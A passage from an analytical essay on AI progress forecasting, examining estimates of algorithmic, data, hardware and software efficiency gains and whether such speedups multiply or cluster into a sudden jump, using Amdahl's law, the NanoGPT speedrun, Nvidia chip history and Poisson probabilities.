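Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger. When they kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, where they had measurements, the total efficiency gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they kept the coefficient *A* fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The narrower range is more informative, because changing the exponent with *A* fixed shifts the curve away from the losses they measured.

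That range includes Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 times, so the two studies don't clearly disagree. The ends of the range correspond to gains of 1.8 and 2.6 times a year, which are much closer together than the totals. Gundlach and colleagues' total has also changed as they revised their work. Epoch AI quotes more than 20,000 times, at a somewhat larger scale, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes 6,930 times.

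Errors in tuning could also matter. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but few have tried to scale LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The finding that two changes dominate is more robust than the estimated total, because it held for every variation of the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

### Why the rate depends on the reference

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Suppose a developer keeps its Transformer recipe unchanged and trains with 100 times as much compute. The recipe's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows sixfold, even though it has not improved relative to the developer's own earlier models.

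Gundlach and colleagues give an example with mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on steadily growing budgets. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. A forecaster could correctly predict rapid progress relative to LSTMs even if developers never improved on their current models.

This creates a risk of double counting in the argument for a sudden jump. If a chip made training compute 44 times cheaper and a developer used the whole gain for a larger run, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by a further factor of 4.3. But the developer is already training Transformers, and the Transformer's scaling law includes everything it gains from the extra compute. Multiplying 44 by 4.3 would be correct only for a developer who would otherwise have trained an LSTM.

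Developers who use little compute have also seen less progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give over ten years.

Byrnes concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of measuring against old methods while compute grows. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, core training methods have probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He admits he has no experience of training language models and wrote the analysis quickly. His estimate also leaves out some important advances, such as methods that let models handle much longer texts, because he could not express them as an efficiency factor.

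### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments could not measure the effect of better data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers once trained on web pages with little filtering. They now select and clean the text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use AI models to generate more.

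In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea for pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They chose one publicly known model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest, UltraFineWeb, came from a far larger collection of web pages, which its makers filtered with a program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

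Over six years, at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. These are efficiency gains of 51 and 24 percent a year. Changing both together gave a gain of 57 percent a year, or a factor of about 15 over the six years, well below the 44 that multiplying the separate factors would give.

This comparison couldn't measure either of the two large changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified, because the oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already used a Transformer, and Patel and Han chose the best balance of model size and data for every run. Their result therefore shows that, at a small scale, data mattered more than the smaller changes to Transformers, but not that it mattered more than the Transformer itself.

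Careful data selection may matter less for large models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so it gains more from careful selection, while a large one can learn from a broader and less polished collection. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs. Patel and Han measured progress with ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, and different data might have done better on a programming test. Most of the newer datasets are selections from the same stock of web pages, so filtering cannot keep bringing gains indefinitely.

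Byrnes cites the falling cost of training a model to the level of GPT-2. Training GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat, a small open model, to the same level cost about $73 in early 2026, or about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better training methods 5, code tuned to the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. He chose these factors so that their product would be 600, so they aren't evidence that such gains multiply. But the example does show that hardware, algorithms, code and data can together produce a very large reduction in cost, in this case over seven years.

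### Falling prices for the same answers

Efficiency in running a trained model is separate from efficiency in training it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured what it cost to run language models on fixed sets of test questions between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used by the lowest market price per token. They also analyzed open-weight models separately, because any company can download and run these models, and competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them.

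Among the open-weight models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 4.7-fold on a mathematics test. After removing the decline in hardware prices, *The Price of Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year. It assumes that hardware costs fall by 30 percent a year, but the underlying figure is a 30 percent rise in performance per dollar, which lowers costs by only 23 percent. The estimate should therefore be about 3.5-fold.

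The choice of models is a larger problem. When the calculation includes every open-weight model, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the uncertainty is large enough that it may not have fallen at all. Across open and closed models, prices also fell at very different rates depending on performance, from 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores to 1.7-fold for the lowest.

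Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per question.

Byrnes accepts the estimate that inference becomes three times more efficient each year but attributes most of the gain to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones distilled from them. Developers can also reduce the compute needed for inference by training a small model for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute reduces inference compute by roughly a factor of 10. Part of the gain in inference efficiency therefore comes from extra training, so multiplying it by the gains in training efficiency could count the same improvement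 twice.

### Estimates from 1.3 to 20 times a year

Epoch AI also reports two higher estimates of progress in training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale of capability and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level fell about 6-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of 2-fold to 50-fold. A different statistical method in the same paper gave an estimate of 20-fold a year.

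Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls, by looking for later models that reached that level with less compute. His median estimate was a 16-fold reduction a year, and his overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Catch-up estimates can be very noisy because they rely on few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve by an absurd factor of 244 million in a year.

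Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a "teacher" model, can also inflate measured efficiency gains. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. That is a saving of about 33 times, but it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation helps other developers catch up, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the teacher. Some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress, so distillation probably doesn't explain all of the measured gains.

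The higher estimates may also reflect real progress that the older ones missed. Ho et al. and Gundlach et al. studied only pretraining, and only up to 2023. Epoch AI cites an estimate that training models to reason at length before answering improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. It also cites estimates that single techniques applied after pretraining were each equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase. If these estimates are right, large efficiency gains have continued since the Transformer, although reasoning uses more compute for each answer.

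| Source | What becomes cheaper | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | training compute for a given loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.4) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | the same, extrapolated from small runs | 2.1 (1.8 to 2.6) |
| Patel and Han | training compute for a given test score, small runs, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6 (1.5 to 1.65) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | training compute for a given level of capability | 6 (2 to 50) |
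| Scher | the same, measured by how fast others catch up | 20 (2 to 200) |
| *The Price of Progress* | inference for a given test score, hardware excluded, 2024 to 2025 | about 3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| Chips | hardware for a given performance | 1.3 |

The ranges in the table come from different methods, so they are not directly comparable. Ho's best guess, including all stages of training, is that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. In 2025, Amodei guessed about 4-fold a year. Byrnes doubts Amodei's figure, because even a somewhat lower average would imply a gain of more than 3,000-fold over seven years. He suspects that it counts some hardware gains twice. For example, if a company buys more chips, its engineers may have to rewrite code just to keep all of them as busy as before. Counting that work as an algorithmic gain, on top of the extra chips, would overstate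 progress.

Whether algorithms improve faster than chips also depends on what one counts. One year of algorithmic progress equals about four years of improvement in chip price-performance if algorithms improve threefold a year, but less than two at Patel and Han's rate. Tadepalli calculates that the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that does not depend on scale is about 9 percent a year, compared with 30 percent for chips. He combines this figure with three faster estimates to get a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

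## When speedups multiply and when they do not

When each speedup is measured with the earlier ones already in place, the total speedup is always the product of the individual ones. This is arithmetic, not evidence for a sudden jump. Forecasters, however, usually know what each change achieved separately, often on different programs, and want to predict what several changes would achieve together. Multiplying the separate factors can give a prediction that is far too high or far too low.

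### Overlapping savings

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, and either of two changes alone would cut that to 60 seconds, a speedup of 1.67. Together, they save 80 seconds minus any seconds that both would have saved.

| How the changes act | Overlap | Time left | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cuts whatever time remains by 40% | 16 s | 36 s | 2.8 |
| Both remove the same waste | 40 s | 60 s | 1.67 |
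| They shorten different parts of the program | 0 s | 20 s | 5 |

The product of the separate speedups is 1.67 × 1.67 = 2.8, so multiplying gives the right answer only in the first row.

Speedups can multiply when they reduce different factors of a program's running time, which is the number of operations multiplied by the time per operation. If a new algorithm needs 40 percent fewer operations and a new chip takes 40 percent less time for each one, the program takes 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of its original time. This assumes that the chip performs the new algorithm's operations as fast as the old one's. If the algorithm skips nine tenths of the operations but leaves the rest in an irregular order, the chip might perform them at a fifth of its usual speed, and the algorithm would make the program 2 times faster instead of 10.

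Two changes to how a GPU runs a language model can remove the same waste, in which case their speedups do not multiply. When an H200 runs Llama 3.1 8B for one user, reading the 16-bit weights takes about 200 times as long as the arithmetic. Storing the weights in 4 bits would make the model almost 4 times as fast. Building the weights into the circuit would eliminate the reading and make the model about 200 times as fast, if the arithmetic took as long as before. Doing both would still make it about 200 times as fast, not 800, because there would be no reading time left for the shorter weights to reduce.

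### Amdahl's law

Changes that shorten different parts of a program follow a rule named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let the original running time be 1, and let a change make a fraction *p* of it *k* times as fast. That part now takes *p*/*k*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*, so

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*).

The speedup stays below 1/(1 − *p*) however large *k* becomes. If the change affects 90 percent of the running time, the limit is 10.

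Suppose a program has one part that takes 90 minutes and another that takes 10. Making only the first part 100 times as fast reduces it to 0.9 minutes, so the program takes 10.9 minutes, a speedup of 9.2. Making only the second part ten times as fast reduces it to 1 minute, so the program takes 91 minutes, a speedup of 1.1. The product of these speedups is about 10, but with both changes the program takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 minutes, a speedup of 53.

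The same thing happens whenever two changes act on separate parts. If one change saves a fraction *x* of the original time and the other saves a fraction *y*, multiplying the separate speedups predicts that the program will take

(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = 1 − *x* − *y* + *xy*.

If two speedups to separate parts of a program save fractions *x* and *y* of its original running time, the program then takes 1 − *x* − *y* of that time. Multiplying the speedups predicts (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which is too long by *xy*. For a 100-minute program with *x* = 0.891 and *y* = 0.09, multiplying predicts 9.9 minutes, but the program takes 1.9.

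When speedups apply to different parts of the work, the overall speedup can never exceed the largest of them. It is the harmonic mean of the parts' speedups, weighted by each part's original share of the time. In this example, a hundredfold speedup and a tenfold one combine to give a 53-fold speedup, rather than the 1,000-fold speedup that multiplying them would suggest.

The order of the changes also affects how much each one seems to help. Speeding up the last 10 minutes makes the program 1.1 times as fast if it comes first and 5.7 times as fast if it comes second. The hundredfold speedup alone makes the program only 9.2 times as fast, so a developer who has just bought a much faster chip has a strong reason to fix parts of the program that nobody had bothered with, and the next gain could follow quickly.

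Mixture-of-experts language models do less arithmetic per token than ordinary ones, but their parts sit on different GPUs, which have to exchange data in every mixture-of-experts layer. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. In its account of a training record with this model, NVIDIA explains that communication increasingly limits training speed as the arithmetic shrinks. Once the exchange takes longer than the calculations that could run at the same time, adding GPUs no longer raises throughput. A chip that only did arithmetic faster would not help much at that point.

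### Gains in different quantities

Multiplying a reduction in training compute by a reduction in one user's waiting time gives a meaningless number. If a new method trains a model with a third of the compute, and a chip like Taalas's then generates the model's answers 74 times as fast, the product is 222. But nothing has become 222 times faster or cheaper, because the first factor applies to the developer's training compute and the second to the user's wait.

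Different quantities can be multiplied only when they form a chain. For example, the cost of a training run is

cost = operations × seconds per operation × dollars per second.

A method that needs fewer operations, code that performs them faster and a cheaper machine each reduce a different factor in the cost of training. Even then, the size of the total speedup depends on whether one measures operations, time or cost. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, cites two analyses of progress since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. Both find that the arithmetic needed to train an equally good model fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 30 over seven years. Parker Whitfill estimates that training time on the same hardware fell by a factor of 707, partly because shorter number formats and better code let a GPU do more operations per second. Hans Gundlach estimates that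 the cost fell by a factor of about 75. Multiplying Whitfill's 707 by the 30 would count the savings in arithmetic twice.

Some improvements barely change any of these quantities. Gundlach and colleagues note that certain changes save little arithmetic but make training more stable, so fewer runs fail. Methods for dividing a model among many GPUs made very large training runs practical without making each operation more productive.

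### Old parts in a new model

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether separate gains predict a combined gain. They started with a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million weights and replaced one component at a time with an older version. For each variant, they tried at least three learning rates, which set how far the weights move in each training step. They compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

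Replacing the modern Transformer's activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule with older versions, one at a time, showed how much each modern version improved efficiency. The four gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as a "retro" Transformer with all four older components. For an LSTM, an older kind of language model, multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9.

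The comparison with the LSTM adds little independent evidence. Its predicted gain of 21.7 and measured gain of 7.9 are the earlier 3.55 and 1.33, each multiplied by about 6, the gain from moving from the LSTM to the retro Transformer. The prediction was too high by a factor of about 2.7 in both comparisons, and the same four changes caused the error.

The size of the error is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues got 1.33 from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7, and 5.9 for the comparison with the LSTM. They did not fit curves for most of the single changes, so 2.7 may be the fairer number to compare with 3.55. The prediction would then be too high by a factor of only 1.3.

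Gundlach and colleagues' suggested explanation is that an old component may do more harm in a modern Transformer than it did among the other old components. If so, testing old components one at a time in a modern Transformer would overestimate how much each new component had contributed. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T because the engine doesn't fit the rest of the car.

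If this is right, the result means nearly the opposite of what it seems to mean. In the example of the 100-minute program, the finished version takes 1.9 minutes. Undoing the smaller change makes it 5.7 times slower, and undoing the larger one makes it 48 times slower. Multiplying these slowdowns gives 275, but the two changes together made the program only 53 times faster. Multiplying the speedups from adding each change separately to the original program gave 10. When changes help one another, measuring by removal therefore overstates their combined effect, and measuring by addition understates it.

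Changes that remove the same waste would produce the reverse pattern. Undoing one would barely slow the system, because the other would still remove the waste, so the product of the individual slowdowns would be lower than the total speedup. With two changes, multiplying the slowdowns from removing each one overstates the total speedup exactly when multiplying the speedups from adding each one alone understates it. This relationship is looser with four changes, as here, but the shortfall still suggests that the changes depend on one another. It therefore gives little support to the argument that improvements fall short because they overlap.

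Forecasters still have reason to be cautious when combining speedups. Many published gains come from experiments that remove one component from a finished model, and multiplying them would overstate the total. Parts that depend on one another may also lose their value when the design changes. Gundlach and colleagues mention that Adam, a popular method for adjusting a model's weights, makes Transformers more efficient to train, although most of the best LSTMs used other methods. Developers who switch to a new architecture might lose some of the small gains they had accumulated on the old one.

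Overlap probably explains some shortfalls, such as the one Patel and Han found when they combined better data with better model recipes. A filter that removes poor text and a recipe that is less affected by poor text may partly solve the same problem.

### Eight ways to speed up one calculation

Computer scientist Charles Leiserson's standard example shows how large the product of several speedups can be when programmers improve neglected code. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2018), the first lecture of an MIT course on writing fast software, he improves a program that multiplies two large matrices. He and his colleagues later used a version of the example in the article *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020). The times below come from slides by FastCode (2024), a group that teaches the same material. Each factor is one time divided by the next.

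| Version | Seconds | Factor over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler optimization switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 |
| Loops divided among processor cores | 3.04 | 18.0 |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 |

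The total is a factor of about 53,000, from almost six hours to less than half a second. (The slides print 1.38 as the factor for dividing the matrices into blocks, but their own times give 2.3.)

The gains come from removing several kinds of waste. Python interprets each step of a program while it runs, which takes far longer than the multiplication itself. A C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand, and Java does something in between. Reordering the loops leaves the number of multiplications the same, but the program then reads numbers in the order they are stored in memory. The processor fetches neighbouring numbers together, so it waits less often. Dividing the matrices into blocks lets the program finish with a small group of numbers while they are still in fast memory. Vector instructions perform the same operation on several numbers at once.

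The speedup from each step depends on the steps before it. The two kinds of vector instructions together made the program 3.3 times as fast, but they saved only 0.9 seconds. They would have made no noticeable difference to the Python version, because the multiplications took up a tiny share of its nearly six hours, so testing them on that version would have made them look useless.

The total gain also depends on whether one counts elapsed time or processor time. Dividing the work among cores makes the program 18 times as fast, but it takes at least 18 cores, so it saves no processor time. In processor time, the total gain is at most about 3,000-fold, which is the relevant figure for anyone who could have used the other cores for something else.

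Programmers already knew every technique in the table, so an expert could probably apply them all within days. The essay *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a similar case, in which the author spent three days rewriting a simulation of chemical reactions from Python into C and made it about 100 times as fast. A laptop could then do work for which a professor had recommended a supercomputer. This is good evidence that large speedups can multiply and arrive almost together when a program starts out very inefficient.

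AI developers have already used up most of this kind of slack. Intel sells a library that does the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds, so a programmer can get nearly the whole factor of 53,000 by calling it. *True Stories* reports that NumPy, a widely used Python library, multiplied two matrices more than 3,000 times as fast as plain Python loops. Neural-network software relies on libraries of this kind. Leiserson's fastest version ran at 42 percent of the processor's theoretical peak, so further tuning on the same machine could make it at most 2.4 times as fast, unless somebody found a way to do fewer multiplications.

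### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest is a better test for AI because its contestants speed up the training of a language model. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) invited anyone to train a small model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on text from a public collection of web pages. Contestants may change almost everything except the text, and they must submit enough runs to show that a new record wasn't luck. Because the GPUs and the text are fixed, the speedup doesn't come from better chips or better data.

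Training took 45 minutes at the start, in May 2024. According to METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports 82 improvements and a 33-fold speedup by July 2026. These gains took about 26 months to accumulate, and each improvement made training a little over 4 percent faster on average.

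The record time fell unevenly, by a factor of 15 in the first eight months and about 2.2 in the next eighteen. Between early October and 19 November 2024, ten new records cut it from 31.4 minutes to 5.03, a factor of 6.2 in less than seven weeks. By mid-January 2025, it was just under 3 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it then stayed near 3 minutes until July. It fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in the autumn.

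The burst in 2024 came from many moderate speedups rather than one large step. The largest gain among the first 21 records was a factor of 1.47, and that record combined four changes. Another, a factor of 1.43, came from adopting newly released software that makes attention more efficient. Such speedups can evidently multiply to a large one within weeks when several people start working on a program that nobody has tuned.

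Most of those gains were available because the starting program was out of date. METR attributed a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from existing papers and software, 3.0 to adaptations of existing techniques, and 1.6 to ideas invented for the contest. A leading AI company that already used the known techniques could have gained little from applying them again. METR also judged that fairly simple ideas contributed a factor of about 21 and deeper ones about 1.5. These figures are somewhat subjective, because a single analyst classified the records with the help of an AI model.

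Jordan's figures for early 2025 show how the gains combined. Training time is the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. The original program needed 10 billion tokens, and the record program needed 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7. The record program was about 15 times faster overall, so the time per token had fallen by only about 10 percent. Contributors had made parts of the code much faster, but they had also added components that require extra work for each token. That extra work probably used up most of the time saved by the faster code.

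Muon, the most influential of the new ideas, shows how much depends on a good fit between algorithm and chip. It is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting the weights after each batch of training text. It changes each matrix of adjustments so that no single direction dominates. The standard way of calculating this is so slow that, Jordan writes, it would have made Muon useless. Muon instead approximates the result with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very fast. In the contest, it needed about a third less text than Adam to reach the same loss, and its extra calculations added less than 2 percent to the running time.

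Gains on a small model may not carry over to a large one. On the small model, the program of mid-October 2024 was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the original. When Jordan scaled it up to a model with 1.5 billion weights, the larger model matched GPT-2's score on a test of common sense for $233 instead of $576, a factor of 2.5. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but Jordan also expects some of the contest's tricks to fail at larger scales. Muon has held up better. The developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it.

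The improvements also took a lot of work. METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked an AI model for an estimate, and both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent of speedup. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. At that rate, the entire contest's 33-fold speedup would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work by one person. METR considers the estimate very uncertain, and early gains were surely easier than later ones.

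*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a second contest, which shows that NanoGPT is not unique. Contestants train a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. The record time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, a factor of 81. The number of artificial datasets used for training fell by a factor of 22, so the time per dataset fell by a factor of about 3.7.

### Nvidia's factor of 1,000

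The longest of these sequences comes from AI chips. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reports that Nvidia's best chip became about 1,000 times as fast at running neural networks in roughly ten years. Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, so this is the company's own account. The table gives each chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second. The last row comes from his later talk, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024).

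| Chip | Peak speed | Factor over the previous chip | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 3.94 | | 32-bit numbers |
| M40 | 6.84 | 1.7 | |
| P100 | 21.2 | 3.1 | 16-bit numbers |
| V100 | 125 | 5.9 | instructions for whole matrices |
| Q8000 | 261 | 2.1 | 8-bit integers in those instructions |
| A100 | 1,248 | 4.8 | skipping of zeros |
| H100 | 4,000 | 3.2 | 8-bit floating-point numbers |
| B200 | 20,000 | 5.0 | 4-bit numbers, two pieces of silicon |

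Dally splits the 1,000-fold gain up to the H100 into four factors that multiply together: 16 from shorter number formats, 12.5 from instructions that do more work at once, 2.5 from smaller transistors, and 2 from sparsity. Sparsity here means setting half of the weights to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip those multiplications. Merritt points out in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article for Nvidia's blog, that only a small share of the gain came from smaller transistors, which used to provide most of the progress in computing.

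The factor of 16 matches the reduction in energy used by the arithmetic. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules, and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much. But shorter numbers would have achieved little without the new instructions. On an older GPU, one 16-bit multiplication and addition took 1.5 picojoules, while fetching and decoding the instruction and its data took another 30. Cutting the arithmetic energy to a quarter would have reduced the total only from 31.5 to 30.4 picojoules, a factor of 1.04.

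Suppose that a new instruction performed 64 of these operations at once, spreading the 30 picojoules across them. Each operation would need 1.5 + 0.47 = 1.97 picojoules, a 16-fold gain. With the cheaper arithmetic as well, it would need 0.84 picojoules, a 37-fold gain, while the product of the separate gains is less than 17. The combined gain is larger than the product because the two changes reduce different parts of the energy use, as Amdahl's law predicts.

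The new instructions also removed much of the waste that a dedicated chip would otherwise remove. In Dally's figures, overhead used 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic for the old instruction, but uses only 16 percent as much for the latest one. Eliminating it would once have cut total energy use 21-fold, but would now cut it by a factor of only 1.16. A forecast that multiplied Nvidia's 12.5 by the full advantage that dedicated chips once had over processors would count the same saving twice.

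Peak speed overstates the gain users received. The factor of 2 for sparsity applies only to models whose developers have set the right weights to zero, and the factor for shorter numbers applies only if a model still works well with them. Dally's slides also report training speeds that Nvidia measured on a standard set of tests. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been two and a half years earlier. Better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast over the same period. If both figures came from the same test, the new chip contributed a factor of 2.7, somewhat less than the 3.2 in the table, and software contributed nearly as much.

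By November 2024, Dally put the increase in peak speed over twelve years at 5,000-fold, but the increase in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold. At full speed, the B200 must therefore use about four times as much power as the K20X. Part of the recent gain came from size, since the B200 joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a factory can make. The 1,250-fold increase is the relevant one for a company limited by its electricity supply.

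A factor of 1,000 in ten years is a doubling every year. The changes behind it were large and mostly multiplied, but Nvidia spread them over six new chips, so the result looked like a fast and fairly steady trend. Some of these changes are hard to repeat. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would reach the minimum of one bit per number. Dally expects better number formats, sparsity and data movement to improve efficiency by another factor of about 10, and smaller, more specialized models to add a factor of 10 to 100. Multiplied together, these would give a factor of 100 to 1,000. But sparsity and smaller models both save work by dropping weights that a model doesn't need, so the product probably counts some savings twice.

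## How likely several large speedups are to arrive together

Several speedups can multiply into a sudden jump only if they arrive within a short time of one another. If they arrive independently, a simple formula gives the probability that this will happen.

### Independent arrivals

Suppose that large speedups arrive at random, at an average of λ a year across chips, algorithms, code and all other sources. In a period of *t* years, the average number of arrivals is *m* = λ*t*. The Poisson formula, the standard one for independent random events, gives the probability of exactly *n* arrivals:

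P(*n*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*n* / *n*!

Here e is about 2.718 and *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Subtracting the chances of zero, one and two arrivals from 1 gives

P(three or more) = 1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2).

With an average of one large speedup a year, the chance of three or more in a given year is 1 − 0.368 × 2.5, or about 8 percent. In a given three months, the average is 0.25 and the chance of three or more is about 0.2 percent.

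The chance of a cluster at some point in a decade is much higher. A decade has 40 quarters, and the chance that at least one of them has three arrivals is about 8 percent. This leaves out clusters that begin in one quarter and end in the next. Counting every three-month period, whatever day it starts on, raises the chance to about 20 percent. The last column of the table gives this approximate figure for several rates.

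| Large speedups per year | Three or more in a given year | In a given three months | In any three months within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 2 | 32% | 1.4% | 73% |
| 4 | 76% | 8% | over 99% |

When *m* is small, the probability is close to *m*³/6, so doubling the rate makes a cluster almost eight times as likely. The answer depends mainly on the rate, which is hard to estimate. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of language-model training, only one change in eleven years, the Transformer, gave a speedup of more than tenfold. None of Nvidia's new chips had more than 5.9 times the peak speed of the one before. These records leave out some sources of speedup, so one tenfold speedup every five years is a reasonable guess for the leading AI models. At that rate, the chance that three arrive within some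 twelve-month period in a decade is about 3 percent.

If smaller speedups count as "large", large speedups happen more often, but several arriving together produce a smaller jump. Five of Nvidia's chips in twelve years each brought a speedup of threefold or more, but three threefold speedups multiply to only about 27. In Davidson's model, effective compute grows by that much in less than three years. Even three tenfold speedups in training arriving on the same day would equal only six years of progress.

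The odds also fall if the argument requires one speedup of each kind. Suppose chips, algorithms and code each produce one large speedup every three years on average, so the total is still one a year. The chance of at least one of each in a given year is (1 − e^(−1/3))³, or 2.3 percent. This may be the better estimate, because two speedups of the same kind are often alternatives, like two rival chips.

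### Why speedups might bunch

The Poisson formula assumes that speedups arrive independently. If they tend to bunch together, several are more likely to arrive at once, and the chance rises proportionally more for short periods than for long ones. Suppose nine years in ten are quiet, averaging 0.5 speedups, and one year in ten is busy, averaging 5.5. The overall average is still one speedup a year, and the chance of three or more in a year rises only from 8 to 10 percent. The chance of three or more in a given three months rises from 0.2 to 1.6 percent.

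Several large speedups can arrive together when a program has been neglected. New techniques accumulate while nobody applies them to the program, and the next person to work on it can use the whole backlog. If one large gain becomes available each year on average and nobody touches the program for five years, the chance that at least three are waiting is 88 percent. The burst of records early in the NanoGPT contest and the tenfold jump in the CPLEX solver both came from such backlogs.

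Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) both accepted that slack, a backlog of unused improvements, can cause a jump, though they disagreed about almost everything else in their written exchange on the speed of AI progress. Christiano expects gradual progress, but he thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused, for some unrelated reason, to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds. A backlog can only be used once, however, and a large one builds up only where few people have been trying to make progress.

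A single discovery can also make several others possible. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, work only below a certain temperature. For decades, the record temperature rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year, and theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic containing copper and oxygen that worked at about 30 kelvin. This led others to try related materials, and one passed 90 kelvin the next year. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts three jumps of at least ten years' progress in 1986 and 1987, all from this family of materials. A new kind of AI model could similarly bring several speedups at once if it suited known algorithms and chips that had been of little use before.

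Developers also bunch gains together when they release a model. If a developer finds six improvements of 1.5 times each in a year and puts them all into one new model, users see an elevenfold gain on a single day. Christiano expects AI products to improve in steps whose size depends on "arbitrary decisions about when to release something". Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He suspects most of its ideas had precedents scattered around the field, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them, and the result shocked specialists.

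Competition limits this effect in language models. Several companies release models at different times, and a new company has taken the lead about every seven weeks, so one company's yearly step is usually larger than the step in the best model available. Competition would limit the effect less if one company pulled far ahead, or if AI systems that search for speedups began to find many at once.

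### Why speedups might spread out

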